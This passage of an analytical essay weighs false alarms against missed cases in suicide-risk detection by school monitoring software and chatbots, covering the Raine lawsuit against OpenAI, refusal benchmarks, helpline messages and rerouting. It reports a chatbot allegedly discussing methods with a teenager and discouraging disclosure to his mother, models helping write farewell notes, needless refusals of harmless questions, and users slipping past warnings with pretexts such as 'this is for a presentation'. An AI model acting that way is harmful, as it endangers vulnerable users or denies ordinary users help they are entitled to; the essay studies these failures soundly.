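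Lawsuits can make false alarms and secrecy more expensive for the district. In August 2025, nine current and former pupils sued over the monitoring in Lawrence. The judge dropped the school board and two administrators from the case but let claims against the district continue under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches, according to The Lawrence Times. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the judge also ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees, over twice the yearly subscription, because it had withheld public records. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

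The district has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a product for which O'Daffer and colleagues found no human review team. If it has none, school staff may now have to do the sorting that Gaggle's employees did.

When the software raises an alert, it is pupils who are searched, questioned and sometimes hospitalised. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that pupils without their own device are probably monitored most, so false alarms affect poorer families more. Pupils are also the ones who may die if the software misses a real case, so many might accept some monitoring if the response were gentle.

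How a school responds to an alert matters as much as the threshold for sending one. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the Tennessee school had misused a product meant to find early warning signs, and wished it had treated the girl's message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. A threshold low enough for a quiet talk with a counsellor then becomes the threshold for an arrest, where a false alarm does far more harm.

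### Average precision and precision at the threshold

If Lawrence officials judged the alerts correctly, precision was a little over one-third, which implies a cost ratio of at least about 2 to 1. As with the imaginary ChatGPT detector, the true ratio could be much higher, because the threshold depends on the least certain alert Gaggle sends.

Here is one way the Lawrence alerts could have been distributed, with invented numbers that match the approximate totals:

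| Signs of risk | Alerts | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| Moderate | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| Weak | 600 | 40 | 560 | 7% |
| All | 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 33% |

Stopping the weak alerts would avoid 560 false alarms and miss 40 pupils, so someone who wants to keep them must think a missed case is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is an average for the weak group. The very weakest alerts might be right only 1% of the time, which would make the ratio 99 to 1. A ratio of 2 to 1 would be correct if every alert had the same one-in-three chance of being real, but the published average doesn't show whether the chances are equal or vary between alerts.

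The ratio also depends on what counts as a real case. If the 10 billion items that Gaggle says it analysed in one school year were from 2020–21, they produced about 360,000 incidents. Even if Gaggle's count of 1,408 saved lives is accepted, that is one life for every 256 incidents, which implies treating a lost life as at least 255 times as bad as a needless alert. That is easy to justify when the alert is an email to a counsellor. The Polk figures aren't enough to calculate a ratio for involuntary examinations, because nobody has published how many of the 72 cases involved pupils who were really in danger.

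Someone with the data can measure precision at the threshold without much difficulty. Lawrence officials adjusted Gaggle's settings after it wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity. Comparing the alerts before and after such a change would show how many disappeared and how many of those had been real. GoGuardian is even better placed, because it asks school staff to confirm or reject Beacon's classification of each alert and lets them mark a pupil as "No Risk". It could sort those responses by the software's score and tell each district how many false alarms the next step up in sensitivity would add for every extra pupil found.

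## Adam Raine's flagged messages

When school software raises an alert, someone at the school at least hears about it. In the best-known lawsuit against a chatbot company, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm and that nobody intervened.

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that Adam began confiding in ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, and that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from telling his mother.

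The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) gives these figures for OpenAI's moderation system:

- It flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.
- Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%.
- The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that Adam was 16, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

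It is unclear who wrote the 377 messages. The system allegedly scored every message, so ChatGPT may have written some of them. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag what ChatGPT wrote to Allan Brooks, a user it had drawn into delusions.

It is also unclear when the scores were calculated. The complaint presents them as scores OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. But the parents filed it before plaintiffs can normally demand a company's internal records, and users never see ChatGPT's internal scores. The family's lawyers may have run Adam's chat history through the public Moderation API after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, not necessarily what its software had registered in April 2025.

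### What the scores measure

A score of 90% in OpenAI's self-harm category means that a message is very probably about self-harm, not that its writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide. Nor does a low score mean that the writer is safe, because a short practical question from someone in great danger could score close to zero.

The complaint alleges that on his last night Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which the Moderation API scored at 0% for self-harm. On the parents' account, ChatGPT's reply acknowledged what he intended, but it carried on with the conversation. In the audit of Ash, by contrast, the conversational model usually gave crisis resources when the classifier missed a case.

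The parents also say that OpenAI's documentation lists an accuracy of up to 99.8% for the Moderation API's detection of self-harm content. Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure of how well the classifier detects rare events. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

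### What different thresholds would have triggered

Suppose OpenAI had sent every message that scored above a fixed threshold to a human reviewer. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio this would imply if the score were the probability of danger, which it is not.

| Threshold for one message | Messages that trigger it | Share of the 377 | Cost of a missed case, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
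| Any flag | 377 | 100% | at least 1 |
| Above 50% | 181 | 48% | 1 |
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% | about 0.1 |

Of the flagged messages, 196 scored 50% or lower, so if flags depend only on the score, the cut-off for a flag must have been 50% or lower.

Even the 90% rule would have given a reviewer 23 chances to notice Adam. So a threshold on single messages could explain the lack of human intervention only if it was extremely high. It is much more likely that no such threshold existed for self-harm.

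A rule could also count flags per week, which would pick up a pattern that no single message reveals. A five-flag rule would not have been triggered at Adam's December rate but would have caught him by April at the latest. The published figures are too rough to give an exact date. If the weekly number rose linearly from the start of December, it would have to reach about 37 by 11 April to total 377. Adam would then have triggered a ten-flag rule around New Year and a twenty-flag rule in early February. With exponential growth, the dates would be late January and late February. The first suicide attempt described in the parents' *First Amended Complaint* was around 22 March, so even the latest of these four dates would have given a reviewer about a month.

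### The false alarms that one case can't show

All of these rules look good when applied to Adam, because we know he died by suicide. His messages can show whether a rule would have flagged him, but not how often it would flag people who are safe.

The parents' figures are equally consistent with two hypothetical rules that would both catch Adam but flag very different numbers of safe users. With 800 million weekly users, a rule that flags one safe user in 100,000 each week would produce about 8,000 false alarms a week, and a rule that flags one in 1,000 would produce about 800,000.

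Counting flags also makes false alarms more likely for people who use ChatGPT a lot. The complaint alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, or about 4,550 a week. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. A user with that many messages, none of them about self-harm, would average four or five false flags a week and trigger a five-flag rule about half the time. If the detector wrongly flags one message in 100, the same user would get about 45 flags a week and trigger the twenty-flag rule as well. The errors also cluster by user, so a crime novelist or a nurse writing up patient notes might get dozens of false flags in a week while most users get none.

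How strongly a pattern like Adam's indicates danger depends on how much more common it is among people in danger than among everyone else. If 0.15% of users are in danger and the pattern is 50 times as common among them, a user who shows it has about a 7% chance of being in danger. If it is 5,000 times as common, the chance is about 88%. A 7% chance would justify asking a reviewer to look but probably not a police visit, whereas an 88% chance might justify both.

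OpenAI could estimate this number by applying a rule to a random sample of accounts and asking clinicians to read the accounts it flags and some that it doesn't. Outsiders can't, because they have only the chats that users or bereaved families choose to release.

### OpenAI's policy on self-harm and the police

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which described how it handled users in crisis. If its systems detected someone planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might refer the case to the police.

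The post described no such route for people who might harm themselves. ChatGPT would respond with empathy, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and suggest a helpline. OpenAI said it was not referring these cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

The threshold formula can't produce a policy of never calling the police if a police visit does any good for a person who is really in danger. H / (H + B) is below 100% whenever B is positive, so a case of certain danger would exceed the threshold. There must be another reason for the policy. One possibility is that officers at the door may do a suicidal person at least as much harm as good, making B zero or negative. Another is that users would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew it might report them. That harm falls on people who never get a visit, and it doesn't depend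 on how certain OpenAI is about any one case.

Many users would probably agree with the policy for one of these reasons. The policy also suits OpenAI, which avoids the cost of assessing these cases and the scandal of sending police to the wrong house. Because users' and OpenAI's interests favor the same policy for adults, the policy is weak evidence of whose costs OpenAI counted.

The case for it is weaker for a 16-year-old, because a company could tell a teenager's parents without involving the police. OpenAI introduced parental alerts after the lawsuit.

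OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT sometimes produced content its systems should have blocked, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". It said it was tuning the thresholds. This change concerned blocking content, not when a person should read a conversation. Lowering a threshold to make up for scores that are too low would also block more harmless replies, unless OpenAI made the classifier better at telling harmful and harmless replies apart.

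### A high threshold or no rule?

When a flag leads to no action, the score may have been too low to trigger the next step, or there may have been no next step. The August policy makes the second explanation more likely for human review. If reviewers received only conversations about harming others, no self-harm score could have brought Adam to their attention, so there is no threshold from which to calculate a cost ratio.

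The lack of review may also follow from the ban on police referrals. In April 2025, a reviewer who became certain that Adam was in danger could apparently not have called the police, and OpenAI had no system for alerting parents. The reviewer could have banned the account, but that might have made matters worse. Even a perfectly accurate review would have had little value, because the reviewer had no useful way to act on it. OpenAI needed a better intervention before it had much reason to choose a threshold for review.

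Choosing not to build one may have done users great harm, but it is a different decision from setting a threshold at 90%. Different evidence would reveal the motive, such as internal emails about whether to fund a crisis team.

The parents allege that OpenAI made a much more deliberate choice about ending conversations. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to engage with self-harm content until May 2024. Five days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly instructed the chatbot to give users who raised self-harm space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. If this is accurate, OpenAI considered having ChatGPT end conversations with people like Adam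 and decided against it at every level of risk.

The parents attribute the change to a wish to keep users engaged. The change also has an innocent explanation, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person feeling rejected. It is hard to infer the motive from the rule alone, because a longer conversation could benefit both the company and the user.

They also point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. This shows that OpenAI had the means to stop a conversation, but not that both refusals should have the same threshold. Wrongly refusing a plea for help could do serious harm, whereas wrongly refusing a request for lyrics does the user almost none, and missing one could bring OpenAI a lawsuit from a publisher.

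Raine's parents argue that any reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. Each of these interventions needs its own threshold. Ending the discussion could also make the suggestion of help less effective, if the user was more likely to accept help from a chatbot that kept talking.

### Too few people to read the flags

Human review would have required staff. The Pulitzer Center investigation into OpenAI's overstretched reviewers opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Its headline describes the team as reading the darkest chats "too late to help".

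How a shortage affects users depends on the order in which reviewers read:

- If they start with the highest scores, the shortage raises the threshold directly. Suppose all flags had the same spread of scores as those in the Raine case. A team with time for 48% of them would in effect have a threshold of 50%, and a team with time for 6% would have one of 90%, whatever the official cut-off was.
- If they read flags in order of arrival, everyone waits longer. A team that receives 10,000 flags a day and reads 9,000 has a backlog of 100,000 after 100 days, which is an eleven-day wait. The official threshold hasn't changed, but B has fallen, because help that comes eleven days late may be useless.
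- If they read a random sample, they miss people at very high risk as often as people at slight risk. This wastes the information in the scores.

However, a shortage of reviewers alone would not easily explain why nobody noticed Adam. If his 377 flagged messages had gone into a queue from which reviewers read only one in 100 at random, the chance that they would have read at least one is about 98%. If only the 23 highest-scoring messages had entered the queue, the chance would have been about 21%. But a reviewer who saw an ambiguous sentence without the rest of the conversation might well have dismissed it.

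Reviewers could also save a lot of time by reading whole accounts instead of separate messages. At five minutes each, Adam's 377 flagged messages would take 31 hours to read. Half an hour with the whole account would probably have told a reviewer more. If a weekly rule picked out 100,000 accounts and each took half an hour, OpenAI would need 1,250 full-time reviewers, far fewer than the 19,000 that the imaginary detector at the start would require. A company that wanted a smaller team could still choose a stricter rule, but that choice would again limit what it would spend to find one more person.

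### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied causing it. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025).

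OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint by Adam Raine's parents quoted "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context. The company gave the full transcripts to the court under seal. In December, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

This wider record could matter a great deal for causation, because it is harder to prove that Adam would have lived without ChatGPT if he had been suicidal for years and had sought help elsewhere. But the same facts strengthen the case for intervening. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that a person is in danger, and Adam had told ChatGPT about his.

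The 100 referrals can also support either side. They show that ChatGPT's threshold for suggesting help was low enough for Adam to cross it repeatedly, so his messages did have an effect. OpenAI says the model's training produces these referrals, so they may not have come from the moderation flags. But if someone is still in crisis after 100 suggestions to seek help, another one will probably achieve little, which is a reason to try something else. Adam's parents say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions.

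*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports OpenAI's further argument that Adam broke its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also blamed others for failing to respond to his "obvious signs of distress" and invoked Section 230, a US law that largely protects online platforms from liability for their users' content. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI had no explanation for what ChatGPT told Adam in his last hours.

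The argument about terms of use is a poor answer to where the threshold should be set, because a ban on discussing suicide doesn't make suicidal users less likely to discuss it. OpenAI's statistics imply that over a million of them do so every week.

No verdict had settled these disputes by December 2026, and the 377 flags remain an allegation. In January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). He paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December the number had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over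 Teen's Suicide* (2026), and several state attorneys general had filed their own suits.

Coordinating the cases lets the families share discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. They could ask OpenAI for the scores it recorded while Adam was alive, any rule for acting on those scores, and the number of other accounts that would have triggered the same rule.

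## Helpline messages, refusals and rerouting in general chatbots

OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. A chatbot can give this advice without involving anyone else. It can also refuse a request, or the company can pass the conversation to a more cautious model.

Helpline messages, refusals and rerouting each cost the company little per use, but some bother harmless users more than others. A helpline message only adds a line to the reply, a refusal withholds the reply, and rerouting changes how the chatbot talks, sometimes for subscribers who are paying to use a particular model. The helpline message should therefore have the lowest threshold. Refusals and rerouting are also more likely to drive customers away, so companies have more reason to limit them.

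### Thirty questions about suicide

The best-known test of refusals is a study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which appeared in August 2025. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes the method. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk categories. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, and sorted the 9,000 replies into direct answers and replies that deflected, generalised or refused.

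The study tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Companies have since replaced all three models. Stamatis and colleagues, who audited the mental-health chatbot Ash, put the same questions to three newer OpenAI models. The table gives the share of direct answers.

| Model | Very low risk (4 questions) | High risk (5 questions) | Very high risk (6 questions) |
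|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56% | 0.2% |

None of the 2024 models answered the very-high-risk questions, which included requests for instructions. Gemini declined to answer a very-low-risk question about how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about which methods are most lethal.

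These percentages are based on very few questions. Gemini would get its 25% if it always answered one of the four very-low-risk questions and never answered the other three. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's 14% comes from a single question, which it answered 81% of the time. Asking a question 100 times shows how consistently a model treats that question, but shows little about how it would treat similar ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly between very-low-risk and high-risk questions, which may be because there were so few questions.

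The differences between chatbots were clearer. HealthDay reports odds ratios for answering a question of 2.01 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini, compared with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT answered a question half the time, Claude would answer it about 67% of the time and Gemini about 8%.

### What the refusals imply about costs

Gemini's refusals are hard to justify at any cost ratio. A death may well be 100,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, so a huge ratio isn't absurd in itself. But nobody learns how to die from the yearly number of suicides, so withholding it prevents almost nothing. That puts B close to zero and the threshold for refusing close to 100%. If Google was worried about the person asking, Gemini could have given the figure and added a helpline message.

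The answers about lethality imply the reverse. Suppose 2% of the people who ask such a question are in danger and would use the answer. Answering is right only if one dangerous answer is no worse than 49 needless refusals. Defenders of answering could argue that the information is easy to find with a web search, so a refusal may stop only one in ten of those people. That raises the limit to 490 needless refusals, which still seems far too low when the harm is a death and a refusal delays a crime novelist by a few minutes.

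ChatGPT's answers don't fit any threshold on the clinicians' risk ratings, so they don't establish that Google mostly feared missed cases and OpenAI mostly feared false alarms. ChatGPT answered 78% of the high-risk questions directly and only 73% of the low-risk ones, whereas a model that refused above some level of risk would answer low-risk questions more often. It also gave no direct answer when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Its responses seem to have depended more on the topic, or perhaps a keyword, than on the level of risk.

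ChatGPT therefore made both errors at once, which no cost ratio can justify. The failure over resources was milder than it sounds, because chatbots that didn't answer directly usually suggested a friend, a professional or a hotline. But ChatGPT kept giving an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current American one.

The test also has limits as evidence about real users. The clinicians rated questions, not the people asking them, and the researchers sent each question without any earlier conversation. They used developer APIs, so the test left out consumer app features such as Claude's crisis banner.

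### Newer models and longer conversations

OpenAI's GPT-5 gave direct answers to 34% of high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 to 79% and GPT-5.2 to 56%. The company released all three within about four months, and its view of the cost of a death is unlikely to have changed that much. The swings look more like side effects of training. A cost ratio inferred from any one of these models would have been misleading by the time the next one came out.

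Stamatis and colleagues also tested whether an excuse would change the replies, by sending the models prompts about suicide and self-harm with and without the words "This is for a presentation". Adding those words raised the share of harmful replies from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1 and lowered it from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. For Ash, which most of the researchers work on, the share rose from 0.4% to 10%. An excuse should lower a chatbot's estimate of the danger only if people in danger are less likely to use it than everyone else. Anyone can type this one, so Ash seems to have given it far too much weight.

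Most recent tests use whole conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes one for which the company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

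The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* finds the same weakness at intermediate levels of risk in four earlier studies. In one, by Lauderdale and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, regardless of how acute the case was. Such a policy would miss nobody who needed a hospital, simply because its threshold is zero.

In the largest test, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that current models are far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide when the user's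 distress should have been apparent. Models increasingly urged the user to seek support and supplied the material in the same reply.

A reply that includes both the requested content and a helpline number can be right if the two interventions have different thresholds. Suppose a helpline message is warranted above a 0.5% risk and a refusal above 10%. A user with a 3% risk who asks for a scene about a suicide should get both the scene and the number. A user with a 40% risk should get the number and, instead of the scene, a careful conversation about how they are feeling. Transluce's complaint is about high-risk users like the second, and adding a phone number doesn't fix a failure to refuse.

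The share of replies containing a helpline number is a poor measure of safety, because a company could quickly raise it to 100% while its model continued to write suicide notes for users.

### How the VERA-MH benchmark weighs the two errors

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Spring Health, an American mental-health company, led its development. One language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model judges the conversation using clinicians' criteria. The judge rates whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do.

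In the version of the rating scale that Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a chatbot that misses signs of risk gets the worst rating, "high potential for harm", and one that sees risk where there is none gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Most people would agree with that order, but the scale doesn't specify how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, so it can't be used to set a threshold.

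The mix of simulated users favours low thresholds even more strongly. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 personas, only ten of whom are at no risk. A chatbot that treated everybody as suicidal would raise false alarms only for those ten. Each of those conversations would get a middle rating on one criterion, and the other four would not apply. If 0.15% of real users are at risk, the same chatbot would be wrong about 99.85% of real users. A developer who tuned a model only for its VERA-MH score could therefore make it unbearable for most users without lowering that score much.

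The benchmark is much more useful for showing what goes wrong after a chatbot has detected a risk. In Bentley and colleagues' study, three clinicians each rated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3, giving 270 ratings per criterion.

| Failure | Ratings | Share of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the risk | 4 | 1.5% |
| Did not ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 144 | 53% |
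| Gave no specific crisis service open at all hours | 41 | 15% |
| Diagnosed the user with a mental-health condition | 27 | 10% |
| Shared information about possible methods | 10 | 4% |

The chatbots almost always noticed the risk but often failed to ask about it. Asking takes little effort and serves the same purpose as the test in Pauker and Kassirer's medical model. A chatbot that is unsure whether "I can't do this any more" is about a job or about suicide can ask before it shows a helpline or refuses anything. This would help most at intermediate risk, where chatbots did worst in the other tests.

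The results should be treated with some caution. Clinicians agreed with one another reasonably well (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but when they disagreed, the most common split was between the best and worst ratings. The automated judges found only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. None of the simulated users was under 18.

Belli and colleagues ran the expanded version in May 2026 on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. The test covers only the model's text, so a company gets no credit for a crisis banner in its app. They report 20 percentages per model instead of a single score, partly because developers might optimise for a single score. Spring Health nevertheless advertises a score of 82 out of 100 for its own AI and says the AI outperformed general-purpose chatbots. All of the paper's authors work for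 Spring Health, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Do helpline messages help?

A helpline message prevents harm only if the user reads it, contacts the service, and gets help there that they would not have found otherwise. There is little public evidence on any of these steps for chatbots. Companies do not routinely publish how many users click on a crisis banner or how many then call. There appears to be no published trial comparing showing a helpline message in a general chatbot with not showing one.

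The closest evidence comes from a 2019 trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock on Koko, a peer-support app. When Koko's software detected a crisis, every user got details of crisis services, and a random half also got a short automated exchange about their reasons for not using them. Only about a fifth of users in crisis said they were very likely to use the services, and a common reason was that they just wanted to chat. Among those who answered a follow-up some hours later, the extra exchange increased use of crisis services by 23%. Only 41% answered, and the trial had no group that was shown no helpline, so it can't measure the benefit of showing one.

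In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) give other reasons why a phone number may achieve little. Some people avoid helplines because they fear the call will lead to being hospitalized against their will. Others want a person to connect them, which clinicians call a warm handoff. In research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, patients engaged more with care after warm handoffs than after electronic referrals. The difference may partly reflect which patients got warm handoffs, and chatbots can't yet provide them.

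The form of the message matters too. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that shows a crisis number and ends the conversation may in effect abandon the user, who may have nobody else to talk to. They cite a test by Judd and colleagues (2025) in which the language model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as signs of suicide risk increased. If other chatbots do the same, the people in the most danger get a phone number instead of further conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise Google's published guidelines for Gemini as redirecting users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

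The right threshold depends on how often the message works. Suppose a needless message does 1 unit of harm, and effective help for someone in danger does 10,000 units of good. If the message brings such help to 2% of the people in danger who see it, the threshold is about a 0.5% chance that the user is in danger. If it brings help to 0.2%, the threshold is nearly 5%. Without better data, nobody can say which success rate is closer to the truth.

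Repetition weakens the case further. If the hundredth message helps only one person in 5,000, its benefit is 2 and the threshold is 33%. Many people who see a hundredth message are probably above that threshold, so showing it may still be right.

There is too little evidence to show that helpline messages save lives, but the evidence doesn't support dropping them either. They burden users so little that a very small benefit would justify them, as long as the conversation can continue. Companies have other reasons to keep them, including laws that require some chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

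A company could improve the evidence without taking help away from anyone. It could randomly vary the wording of the helpline message, offer some users a button that starts a text chat with a counsellor, and count how many users reach a counsellor. It could also show a message to a random half of the people just below the current threshold, who now see none, and ask everyone in that group a day later whether they had sought help and whether the chatbot had annoyed them. This would measure B and H at the current threshold.

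### Rerouting and the users who objected

In early September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Reasoning models take longer to work out a reply. The switch would happen regardless of which model the user had chosen.

Users noticed the switching in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on X that the system switched models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Many subscribers were angry, particularly those attached to GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer style. They complained that ordinary emotional messages triggered the switch, that they couldn't turn it off, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

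Rerouting individual messages makes false alarms very noticeable to people who often talk about their feelings. If the system wrongly reroutes 1% of harmless emotional messages, a user who sends 20 a day has about an 18% chance of a needless switch on a given day and a 76% chance in a week. These figures assume the errors are independent, though in practice they would probably cluster by user. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets would rarely notice a needless switch.

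On 14 October Sam Altman responded to such complaints in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive to make sure we were being careful with mental health issues", and acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental-health problems. He said OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. The next day he added that OpenAI would still treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently from other users.

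The head of an AI company rarely says openly that it accepted many false alarms to avoid missed cases. Altman's explanation for the change is less clear. If OpenAI simply became less cautious, it raised the threshold, and more people in distress would go without the more careful replies. It could spare harmless users without missing more people in danger if its new tools are better at telling the two groups apart. Altman suggested that the tools had improved but gave no error rates. Two weeks later, OpenAI estimated that over a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate measures users' distress, not how well ChatGPT responds to it, but it shows how many people a mistake in relaxing the restrictions could affect.

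Altman's description of who was affected is also a little too narrow. A person with depression who wants help planning a birthday party suffers from a needless switch as much as anyone else. The threshold should depend on whether someone is in danger during that conversation, and most people with a mental-health condition aren't in danger most of the time.

In the two-party model, rerouting has a fairly large b. The people it annoys pay for subscriptions, know what has happened and can cancel. Someone in distress whom the system fails to reroute will probably never find out. So complaints push the threshold upwards, whether or not it was too low. The angry subscribers may well have been right that the first version triggered too easily, but they would have complained in much the same way if OpenAI had set the threshold perfectly.

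### Safety summaries and better detection

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

Taking recent signs of distress into account can help a lot. Suppose a practical question that looks harmless by itself comes from someone in danger 1% of the time. If recent signs of distress are 20 times as common among these people as among everyone else who asks, a user with such signs has about a 17% chance of being in danger, and a user without them has a chance below 1%. ChatGPT can then be more careful with the first user and more relaxed with the second without changing the threshold.

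OpenAI tested the change on simulated high-risk cases it had designed to be difficult. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Related updates for long single conversations brought improvements of 16% and 50%, respectively.

OpenAI doesn't say whether these are relative or percentage-point increases. If ChatGPT previously responded safely in 45% of self-harm cases, a relative increase of 39% would bring that to about 63%, while a 39-point increase would bring it to 84%. The unsafe share would be about 37% in the first case and 16% in the second.

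A rise in safe responses also doesn't show that detection has improved, because lowering the threshold would increase them too. These invented figures for 100,000 ambiguous requests, 1,000 of them from people in danger, illustrate the difference between better detection and a lower threshold.

| Detector | Cases found | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
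| Old detector with a lower threshold | 700 | 300 | 12,000 |
| Better detector | 700 | 300 | 4,000 |

Both changes raise the number of cases found by 40%. The lower threshold adds 35 false alarms for each extra case. The better detector finds the same extra cases with fewer false alarms than before. The two changes differ only in the last column, for which OpenAI published no figure.

It did publish a comparison of ordinary chats, in which users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries. This is some evidence against a sharp increase in false alarms, but the test could easily miss a smaller one. If one user in 100 got a worse, over-cautious reply and the other 99 chose at random, the replies with summaries would still win 49.5% of the comparisons. Reliably distinguishing that from 50% would take nearly 80,000 comparisons.

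The average also doesn't show that the over-cautious replies would go mainly to people who had told ChatGPT about their distress, because those are the people it has notes on. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. Unlike a mistaken flag on a single message, which affects one reply, a mistaken note can affect every relevant conversation until OpenAI deletes it.

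OpenAI could estimate the false-alarm rate by simulating users who had a crisis a few weeks ago and now want help with chemistry homework or the side effects of a prescription, then measuring the share who get a refusal. This would give a much better estimate than a survey of everyday chats.

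## Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Unlike a helpline message, which leaves the next step to the user, an alert notifies someone else. ChatGPT has two alert systems, one that notifies teenagers' parents and one that notifies a contact chosen by an adult user.

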